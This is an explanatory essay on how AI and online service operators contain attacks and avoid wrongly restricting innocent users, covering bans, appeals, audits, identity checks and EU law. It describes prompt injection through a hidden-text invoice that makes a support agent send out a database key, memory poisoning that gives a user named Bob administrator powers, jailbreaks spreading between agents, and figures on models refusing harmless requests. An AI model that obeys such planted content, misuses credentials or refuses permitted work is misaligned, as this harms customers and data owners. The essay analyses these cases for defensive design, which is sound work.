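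### How companies contain an attack automatically

Corporate security systems already act against accounts and machines without waiting for a human operator. For example, automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender combines alerts from several products to confirm an attack before acting, according to the security blog jeffreyappel.nl. It can then disable a user's account, block a machine's traffic or contain an IP address.

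Speed is the main argument for automation. About half an hour into one attack that Microsoft describes, intruders used a stolen account to try to encrypt a company's devices. Defender had already identified the account as compromised and contained it, which protected the devices Defender managed. When the intruders switched to other stolen accounts later that day, Defender contained those too, but it did not extend the defense to employees who resembled the first victim.

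The system affects some bystanders by design. Microsoft says that when the system detects an attack on a device, it contains the device and the user accounts on it. On a shared computer, that could disconnect a colleague who had logged in earlier. This is a reasonable precaution because someone who controls a computer can often steal the passwords or session tokens of everyone who has used it. But the earlier login shows only that the colleague's credentials may have been exposed, not that the colleague took part in the attack. If the system can cancel those credentials and issue new ones, the colleague can keep working.

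Microsoft's safeguards include releasing contained accounts and devices after an investigation. Administrators can also exempt accounts in advance, although Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken the protection. For containment by IP address, they can exempt individual addresses or whole ranges. Microsoft says its researchers' investigations help maintain a high signal-to-noise ratio, but this doesn't show how many innocent employees lose access for each attack the system stops.

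Some security systems also compare each employee with a *peer group*, such as people in the same job. This can reveal an accountant who suddenly downloads thousands of engineering drawings, but it can also flag the only accountant who works at night. The comparison becomes more dangerous if a system searches for accounts that resemble a known attacker's. Suppose a thief uses an accountant's login and opens 40 files, 38 of which the accounting team uses every day. The other accountants will look most like the thief. The system should instead search for what distinguished the thief from the real accountant, such as an unfamiliar computer or a transfer to an outside server.

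### A malicious document from one customer

Suppose a company sells accounting software and uses AI agents for customer support. A customer uploads an invoice with hidden instructions to send a key for the customer database to an outside address, and an agent follows them. A monitor detects the transfer a minute later.

The company can immediately block the document everywhere by its *fingerprint*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Different files almost never have the same fingerprint, so hardly any innocent document will match. But changing one character gives the file a new fingerprint, so the company may also want to detect the hidden-text technique. That broader filter needs testing on harmless documents first.

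The company should cancel the stolen key just as quickly, everywhere it works. This requires no judgment about any customer. If all the support agents use the same key, canceling it will interrupt every conversation, which is a good reason to give each agent its own short-lived key.

The sender's account is harder to judge. The customer may be the attacker, or may have received the invoice from a supplier and uploaded it in good faith. The company can pause uploads and refunds on the account while a person investigates. It should also check other conversations in which an agent opened the same file, since those customers may also be victims.

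One person's attack does not justify distrusting customers who share that person's country or writing style, because one offender is very weak evidence about everyone else in a large group. The attacker can also register from another country or have a chatbot rewrite the next message, while honest customers would remain under suspicion.

| What the company has learned | Immediate response | Who it affects | When it ends |
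|---|---|---|---|
| The document's fingerprint | Block exact copies | Anyone who uploads the file | When the file is no longer a threat |
| The stolen key | Cancel it and issue a new one | Any agent using the key | When the new key works |
| The sender's account | Pause uploads and refunds | One customer | After a day, unless a person extends it |
| Other conversations with the same file | Check what the agent did | Customers in those conversations | When the check is finished |
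| The sender's country or writing style | None | Nobody | Not applicable |

The agents' memory needs the same limits. A useful note would record the file's fingerprint, the account that uploaded it and that nobody yet knows whether the customer was responsible. A note saying "Be careful with invoices from Portugal" would turn one incident into a policy that nobody had approved.

The invoice could also contain a false accusation against another customer. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help desk agent that reads a planted log entry claiming that a user named Bob is an administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator powers and saves the claim, so it also trusts him in later sessions. An attacker could get a rival blocked in the same way, unless the agents reported accusations in uploaded files without storing them as facts.

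### How long should a restriction last, and who should approve it?

A temporary restriction needs less evidence than a permanent one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder also controls a second customer's account. That is above the earlier 2% threshold for mild friction but far below the 50% needed for an ordinary ban, so the company should pause the account for an hour rather than close it. Repeated pauses need more evidence, since the harm to an innocent customer adds up.

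Stored suspicions need expiry dates because they don't reliably fade on their own. In one example in *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction that an attacker planted in an agent's memory in the first session was still at the top of that memory before session 20. Agents may also miss corrections. In Kwon's tests, the memory products updated Alice's status if the change came up in the conversation, but they kept the old claim when the change happened elsewhere, and the agent then wrongly granted about 70% of requests. So if a support manager clears a customer in the company's ticket system, the agents may keep treating that customer as a suspect.

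To correct a shared note, the company has to find every agent that received it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that controls who may read each note and which version is current. The service also tracks where each note came from and how it moves between agents. With those records, the company could withdraw a false accusation from every agent that uses the service.

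Some records should last longer than others, though. Ash lost track of a real impostor because the impostor opened a new channel. A verified fingerprint or a confirmed attacker's account ID can stay on record for a long time because it rarely matches anyone else. A guess about someone's intentions should expire within days unless new evidence supports it.

Some actions can't be undone. The company can reopen an account, but it can't make people forget an email that calls a customer a criminal. An agent should therefore be able to pause an account by itself, but it should not be able to announce accusations, delete a customer's data or ask other companies to block someone by itself.

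OpenAI gives similar advice to developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It tells them to reject unauthorized actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and "fail closed", meaning the agent must not proceed if nobody is available to review the action. Permanently closing a customer's account should also require human approval. If no reviewer is available, the agent should leave the account open, but it can keep uploads blocked for a little longer if there is still a serious risk.

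Human approval helps only if the reviewer sees the evidence. A reviewer who reads "Uploaded the same file as a suspended account; no other connection" can much more easily notice that the customer may be a victim than one who reads only "High risk: matches known attacker," which gives them little to question.

### When the users are copies of one agent

An operator's users may be AI agents, and many may be copies of one agent. Copies are much more alike than people who share an employer or a nationality. Kwon ran models at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, and treated each model's answer to a given scenario as fixed. Under these conditions, a document that fools one copy will very probably fool another.

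Even different models can share a weakness. All seven agents that So and colleagues tested misused the stranger's login at similar rates when the note had no owner. A small fix, adding a tag at the end of the note to name the owner, had very different effects across models. Grok 4.7 stopped misusing the login, while Claude Sonnet 5 still did so in 28 of 35 runs. The company in the example should therefore protect every copy of its support agent at once, but test the protection separately on each model it uses.

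Attacks can also spread between agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a 2024 demonstration of a jailbreak that spread through chats in simulated populations of up to a million agents, all using the same model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested two simulated robots, Alice and Bob. When a single request to the model controlled both, an attack on Alice also affected Bob in three of five runs in one test and all five in another. Using a separate request for each robot stopped the attack from spreading, but an attack in either robot's own observations could still affect that robot.

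How much an operator should suspect other copies of an agent depends on why the first one misbehaved. Suppose a shopping agent tries to break into a website. Investigators think there is a 60% chance that its owner told it to, a 30% chance that it followed hidden instructions on a web page, and a 10% chance that the task triggered a flaw in the model. If each cause would affect every copy exposed to it, another copy following the same owner's instructions has a 60% chance of misbehaving, one that reads the same page has a 30% chance, and one that does the same task for someone else has a 10% chance. A copy that shares only the underlying model is no more suspect than before.

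Under the earlier thresholds, the operator could ban the owner's other copies but should only pause or check the rest. The clustering measure ρ is therefore close to 1 for copies with the same owner, instructions and inputs, but may be close to 0 for copies that work for unrelated people.

An operator with access to the agent can also repeat the incident, which it can't do with people, by giving a fresh copy the same task and web page in an isolated environment. If the copy behaves properly in 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior under those conditions is probably below 3%. The test is less reassuring if the agent can tell that it is being tested, or if the operator can't reproduce the agent's memory and instructions. But it is much better evidence than resemblance, and it may take only a few minutes.

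Pausing every copy would also burden the people who depend on them. If the trials reveal a flaw that only one kind of task triggers, the operator can block that kind of task for every copy and let them continue other work. Pausing them all makes sense only if the flaw could cause serious harm and the operator can't tell which tasks trigger it.

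## How can wrongly suspected users be found and spared?

An operator can't rerun an incident with a person, as it can with a copy of an AI agent. The operator usually learns that it has banned an innocent user only when the user complains, and many people never do.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

When Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, it began publishing how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), fewer for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

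| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

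Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic's filters became less accurate, its reviewers became more careful, or it made one large mistake and corrected it.

Anthropic's published figures don't show how many accounts it wrongly banned in six months. The number is 42,000 if it caught every mistake on appeal, and about 1.2 million if 10.6% of all the bans were mistaken. There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, so the 0.37% in the last row leaves out every innocent person who gave up or opened a new account instead. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and they are probably innocent more often than people who didn't, since somebody who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to defend each one. But reviewers can also wrongly refuse an appeal, and then an innocent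 user counts as a guilty one.

Bulk fake accounts make the totals especially hard to interpret. Suppose 10.4 million of the 11.4 million bans closed such accounts, and none of those bans were appealed. Anthropic would then have overturned 4.2% of the other million bans. An ordinary customer would care about that rate, but the overall rate of 0.37% hides it.

The false positive rate is the share of *innocent users* whom Anthropic bans, so calculating it requires the number of innocent users as well as the number of mistaken bans. Anthropic also doesn't break its bans down by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were based on a linked account, a network address or some other resemblance to an abuser.

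Social media companies overturn many more of their decisions than Anthropic does. In their EU transparency reports for the second half of 2025, the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes had reversed their decisions in about 39% of the complaints they decided. Many of these complaints concern a single post or video, which a company can restore with much less risk than a suspected attacker's account, so the higher rate doesn't mean the platforms make four times as many mistakes as Anthropic.

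### When the operator finds the mistake first

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status updates, attributes the mistake to an unspecified "issue". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the issue in less than three hours, restored the accounts and emailed the people affected. Restoring accounts this way is much better than making everyone appeal. But users whose accounts are restored without an appeal may not be counted in the appeal figures, so a company could wrongly suspend thousands of users and still report a low overturn rate.

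Appealing quickly may leave a user worse off. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a mass suspension that summer, possibly the same one. Madbaron appealed immediately and received a rejection that seemed automatic. Madbaron says OpenAI then restored the accounts of people who had waited, but its support staff said they couldn't reopen a final decision. A representative replied that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the case by hand. If so, Madbaron's ban wasn't part of the error.

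Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but a rule that appeals are final is hard to defend once an operator finds a fault in its own system. The operator should then reopen every appeal it refused because of that fault, even if the users don't ask again.

Careful review also isn't prohibitively expensive for a company operating at Anthropic's scale. In six months, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals. If a person spent 15 minutes on each appeal, the work would take about 99,500 hours, or some 110 full-time reviewers over that period.

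### Auditing a random sample

A better way to estimate the number of mistaken bans is to investigate a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never complained. If reviewers examined 1,000 bans and found that 30 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%, or roughly 230,000 to 460,000 of the 11.4 million accounts. Even an audit this small would give a much narrower range than the appeal figures do.

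The operator has to take a separate sample of the bans based on resemblance. If they make up 1% of all bans, a random sample of 1,000 bans will include only about ten of them, and even three mistakes among those ten would hardly change the overall error rate. A separate sample of 1,000 of these bans would show whether the method for linking accounts works. The operator could also sample by country and language to learn whether its mistakes fall mainly on the same groups.

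Reviewers who know that a system flagged an account may tend to agree with it. The operator can reduce this bias by mixing in accounts the system never flagged and not telling reviewers which are which. It should also let them answer "can't tell", because four ambiguous requests about network security may not reveal the user's intentions. If reviewers can't judge 20% of the bans, the operator should publish that figure too instead of counting those bans as correct.

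For mild abuse such as spam, the operator can test its flags more directly by leaving a small random share of flagged accounts unrestricted and watching what they do. If most of them never send spam, the flag was wrong or the danger had passed. The operator can't do this with people it suspects of building a weapon.

An audit also reduces users' privacy, since somebody has to read their conversations. The operator can limit this by removing names and sampling no more conversations than the audit needs. If the operator has promised a customer not to keep any data, there may be no conversations to audit.

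### Choosing something milder than a ban

Audits find mistakes after the operator has made them, but the operator can also make each mistake less harmful. Wilson, Goh and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue in *Predictive Response Optimization* that most work on online abuse has tried to classify users more accurately and neglected what the service should do next. A service that can only ban people or leave them alone can adjust only the score at which it acts. A "soft" measure, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) or a code sent by text message, gives the service another option.

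The earlier comparison between a ban and an extra check shows why this helps, and the effect is larger for ordinary abuse than for catastrophic harm. Suppose the check prevents 80% as much ordinary abuse as a ban. With the same invented figures, the ban is then better only for accounts with more than about an 83% chance of being hostile, instead of 50%.

Wilson and colleagues built a system that makes this comparison for every flagged account. It uses past cases to predict how much abuse and how much cost to users would follow from each possible measure, then chooses the measure with the lowest value of

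predicted abuse + w × predicted cost

The weight w is the amount of abuse the company will tolerate to avoid one unit of cost. The company can set a limit on the total cost, and the system regularly adjusts the weights to stay within it. The system also experiments with different measures, because abusers may learn to get around one that used to work.

Meta tested this against *scraping*, the automated copying of users' information, on accounts that its classifiers had flagged with at least 90% precision. It randomly assigned about 1.1 million Instagram accounts to the new system or the existing crude rules, which typically disabled every account above a certain score and ignored the rest. The new system could also log an account out, show a warning, or ask for a CAPTCHA or a texted code. Over two weeks, scraping was 59% lower in the new system's group. On Facebook the reduction was only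 4.5%, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to better existing rules and less tuning of the new system. Neither test found statistically significant harm to users, measured by how many days they were active and how often they filed bug reports.

These results support using a wider range of measures, but they are weaker evidence that innocent users were unharmed. About one in ten of the flagged accounts was innocent. If those users had lost a tenth of their active days, the group's average would have fallen by only about 1%, and a small change among the abusers could have hidden it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "power users", honest people whose activity looks automated. There are so few of them that treating them too harshly barely affects the overall figures.

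Measuring a defense's harm to a particular group separately can help spare wrongly suspected users. After Meta saw signs that its anti-scraping system was too harsh on people who used Instagram through a phone's web browser, it had the system count their lost activity as a separate harm. Their active days rose by 68%, and scraping fell by 12%, though Meta compared one week with another and didn't run a controlled experiment. An AI operator could try the same method with security workers or people who write in a particular dialect.

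Soft measures can also fail individual users badly. A bug in one check, which asked people to upload photos of their faces, left some users stuck because they couldn't complete it. The system stopped using that check within two days, without an engineer intervening. That protected later users, but someone still had to help those who were already stuck.

### How the measures compare

For an AI service, the main options are roughly these, from mildest to harshest:

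| Measure | What an innocent user loses | Why it may fail against a hostile user |
|---|---|---|
| Delay while an automatic check runs | Seconds or minutes | The check may miss a disguised request |
| Rate limit | Speed on large jobs | One answer may be enough to do harm |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The stronger model's abilities | The weaker model may give the same help |
| Identity verification | Privacy, and access for people without accepted documents | A hostile user can have real documents or borrow some |
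| Suspension | Work, conversation history and paid time | The person can open another account |

The best measure depends on the attack as well as the strength of the evidence. A limit of 100 requests a day per account would hardly have slowed the distillation network that Anthropic described, whose accounts averaged about 670 exchanges in total. The same limit would be much more effective against one person who tries thousands of versions of a jailbreak.

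A mild measure can also become harsh if it lasts. If a check adds 20 seconds to every request, a programmer who sends 60 requests a day loses 20 minutes a day, or about 73 hours over a working year of 220 days. The same programmer would lose about 40 hours to a week's suspension. An operator should therefore track how much time each user loses in a month, not just the length of each delay.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access

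OpenAI has tried most of these measures on people who use its models for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was better at security work than its predecessors. OpenAI's documentation page *Cyber Safety* explains that automatic monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead. An affected user could regain access to the stronger model by joining the Trusted Access for Cyber program.

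OpenAI's Trusted Access program exists because a request often doesn't reveal what the person intends. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or a thief who has stolen it. OpenAI therefore asks for evidence about the person. At launch, individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team.

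By June 2026, OpenAI had several levels of access. It could ask applicants about their organization, its security skills and the work they wanted to do, and approval wasn't automatic. Approved users could work only on systems they owned or had permission to test. They also had to keep this work separate from any product they offered to customers, which stopped a company from passing its trusted status on to strangers.

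The program's value is clearest in tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and rates as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a security flaw, while the version with a form of trusted access called Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For tasks that simulate an attack on a network with its owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Approved users still face limits, since Astra completed only 3.5% of the tasks in a test of much broader cyberattack requests.

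The same figures show how much honest security workers lose when they lack approval. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will prevent some legitimate work to fix weaknesses. Daybreak Blue began with a limited set of organizations, so at first many qualified people couldn't get it, however good their evidence.

### Did OpenAI stop judging whole accounts?

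According to the *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases". This would help wrongly suspected users because a request-level check affects only the suspicious request. Under an account-level check, a security worker who sets off the monitor in the morning may get a weaker model for an unrelated task in the afternoon.

OpenAI carried out part of the plan. For its later GPT-5.6 models, a suspicious request can trigger an extra automatic check that delays the answer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI says the notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. This is much gentler than sending an account's traffic to an older model.

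But if somebody sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on all their requests to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the topic. OpenAI also planned to let activity in Codex, its coding tool, affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT. The checks end after a period without enough risky activity, but new risky activity can extend them, so they may never end for a person whose job is testing networks. Reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button doesn't lift the checks.

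OpenAI made more use of account-level measures with Astra, though it calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". On accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use security requests it would normally allow. OpenAI can also monitor an account more closely, invite the user to apply for Trusted Access, remove access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity abilities, or impose a ban.

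OpenAI had reason to keep looking at accounts, since it expects some attackers to split a task across sessions, accounts and products. Checks on individual requests matter most for organizations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, because it has little history to review. For these organizations, OpenAI adds such checks to its usual suspensions.

An operator can use an account's history to decide how closely to inspect new requests, and decide what to withhold based on the request itself. A security worker under suspicion would then wait longer for an answer about network attacks, but could still get normal help with a spreadsheet.

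OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that they may interrupt long-running agent tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In biology tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that they didn't allow also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. A biologist who sends 20 similar harmless requests a day would get about one refusal a day instead of one a week.

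### The cost of proving who you are

Identity verification lets an operator treat a person as an individual instead of as a member of a suspicious group. A virologist whose questions look dangerous can show that a university employs them. A hostile user's spouse can show that they are a different person who shares the same address. For these users, submitting a document may be a small burden compared with losing access.

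Other people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many others have documents that online checks don't accept. The passport complaints about Anthropic suggest that some people fear losing their account because of a check. OpenAI considers how much an applicant can strengthen the wider security community, which presumably favors an established company over a student or a hobbyist. It is also taking steps to restrict access in "high-risk jurisdictions", where an honest defender may have no way to earn its trust.

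When a group is both wrongly flagged more often and less able to complete the identity check, the two disadvantages multiply. Suppose an operator flags 1% of innocent people in one group, and 5% of those flagged can't complete the check. In another group, it flags 3% of innocent people, and 30% of those flagged can't complete the check. Then 0.05% of innocent people in the first group lose access, compared with 0.9% in the second, which is 18 times as many. An operator that compared only the flag rates could conclude that the second group was just three times as badly off.

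Verification also creates a risk for people who pass it. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor used such photos to review appeals about users' ages, so people who tried to correct a mistake about their age had put their identity documents at risk of theft.

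An operator can reduce these burdens by asking for the least revealing evidence that answers its question. It doesn't need to know users' nationalities to check whether two accounts belong to different people. To check whether someone works in security, it could have an employer or a professional body vouch for them instead of asking for a passport. After the check, it can keep the result and delete the document. People who don't want to be verified should still be able to use everything that isn't dangerous.

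A criminal with no record can also pass the check, and an attacker can take over a trusted person's account. OpenAI lists stolen trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security. Verification is more useful for clearing people the operator suspects on weak grounds than people whose own requests already show an attempt to cause harm.

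### Should the operator tell people that it is restricting them?

Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page system card that it would secretly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers about AI development, then dropped the plan after a day of criticism. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would instead visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and that programs using the model through Anthropic's developer interface would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" on secrecy but kept the restriction itself, which it said protected the US lead in AI chips and software.

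Operators have a serious reason for secrecy, because an attacker who sees a notice after every blocked request can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. If the operator instead returns a slightly worse answer, the attacker has to work out whether each of a hundred versions got through. Meta's experiment offers some support for secrecy. A visible warning to suspected scrapers cut scraping by 15% in its first test, but a month later some abusers were resuming almost immediately after seeing it. The system's use of the warning fell from 13% of the time to 4%. Overall scraping kept falling, though, because the system had other measures to switch to.

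The objections to secretly altering suspected distillers' answers also apply to hidden restrictions. An innocent user can't contest a restriction they don't know about, and a well-organized attacker is more likely to notice it. Hidden restrictions also eliminate appeals, one of the few ways the operator learns about its mistakes, so its error rate looks very low regardless of how many users it wrongly restricts.

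A company can keep its detection method secret without hiding the result. OpenAI publishes a summary of Astra's safeguards but leaves out details it thinks would help attackers. A notice can similarly say that a payment method linked the account to an abuser, without naming the other account or explaining how the system weighed the link. The abuser would learn to use a different card next time, which is a real drawback, but the abuser's spouse would know what to dispute.

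An operator may be justified in briefly delaying notice to a suspected user during an investigation into serious harm, since a warning could lead a suspect to destroy evidence. The operator should set a date for the notice in advance and have a person approve any extension. It shouldn't give deliberately wrong answers in the meantime, because it can refuse or limit the request instead.

### Rights to reasons and an appeal in the EU

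After Anthropic suspended its accounts, the Argentine company Belo said it never got an explanation. EU law gives some users a right to one, but the law wasn't written with chatbots in mind, and its coverage is uneven.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries. Under Article 17, a company that stores information for users must give reasons when it suspends someone's account because of illegal content or content that breaks its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. This requirement doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

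Articles 20 and 21 add requirements for *online platforms*, which store users' content and distribute it to the public. These platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and can't leave the outcome of a complaint entirely to automated systems. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision isn't binding. Small companies are largely exempt.

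One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes about social media between November 2024 and August 2025, more than 3,300 of them within its remit. It has since begun to accept disputes over suspended accounts, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith and tell users about them. They must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, and disclose their use of automated moderation, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

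It is much less clear how far this helps someone who loses access to a chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA. A page that a user creates with an AI tool and publishes could plausibly count as content on a platform, but a private conversation reaches nobody else. Article 17 also concerns restrictions based on content the user provided, so an operator that bans someone only because their account is linked to an abuser's could argue that the article doesn't apply.

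The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more AI services, because it applies to any company that handles personal data while offering services to people in the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows them. In the first two cases, the person has a right to get human review, give their side and contest the result.

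| Measure against a user in the EU | DSA | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds' delay or one weaker answer | Probably not covered | Almost certainly not significant enough |
| Suspension over a private conversation | Uncertain | Possibly, if no person really decided and the user depends on the service |
| Suspension over content published on a platform | Covered | Possibly, on the same conditions |
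| Suspension of a whole company | Depends on the service | Doesn't protect the company, but may protect an employee |

A nominal review by a person isn't enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The drivers had lost their income, which makes their case stronger than that of most chatbot users. A freelance programmer who can't finish a contract without an AI account might be in a similar position.

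Article 22 can also cover scores that one company passes to another. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be a decision under the article if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that shares a list of suspected abusers might be responsible for the decision to ban them if other companies ban everyone on the list without further checks.

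The right of access may be the most useful right for someone whom an operator has linked to a stranger. A person can ask what data a company holds about them and, where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must be clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used and how. If the company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. When evidence is too sensitive to disclose, an operator can voluntarily take the same approach and let an independent reviewer examine the link between the accounts on the user's behalf.
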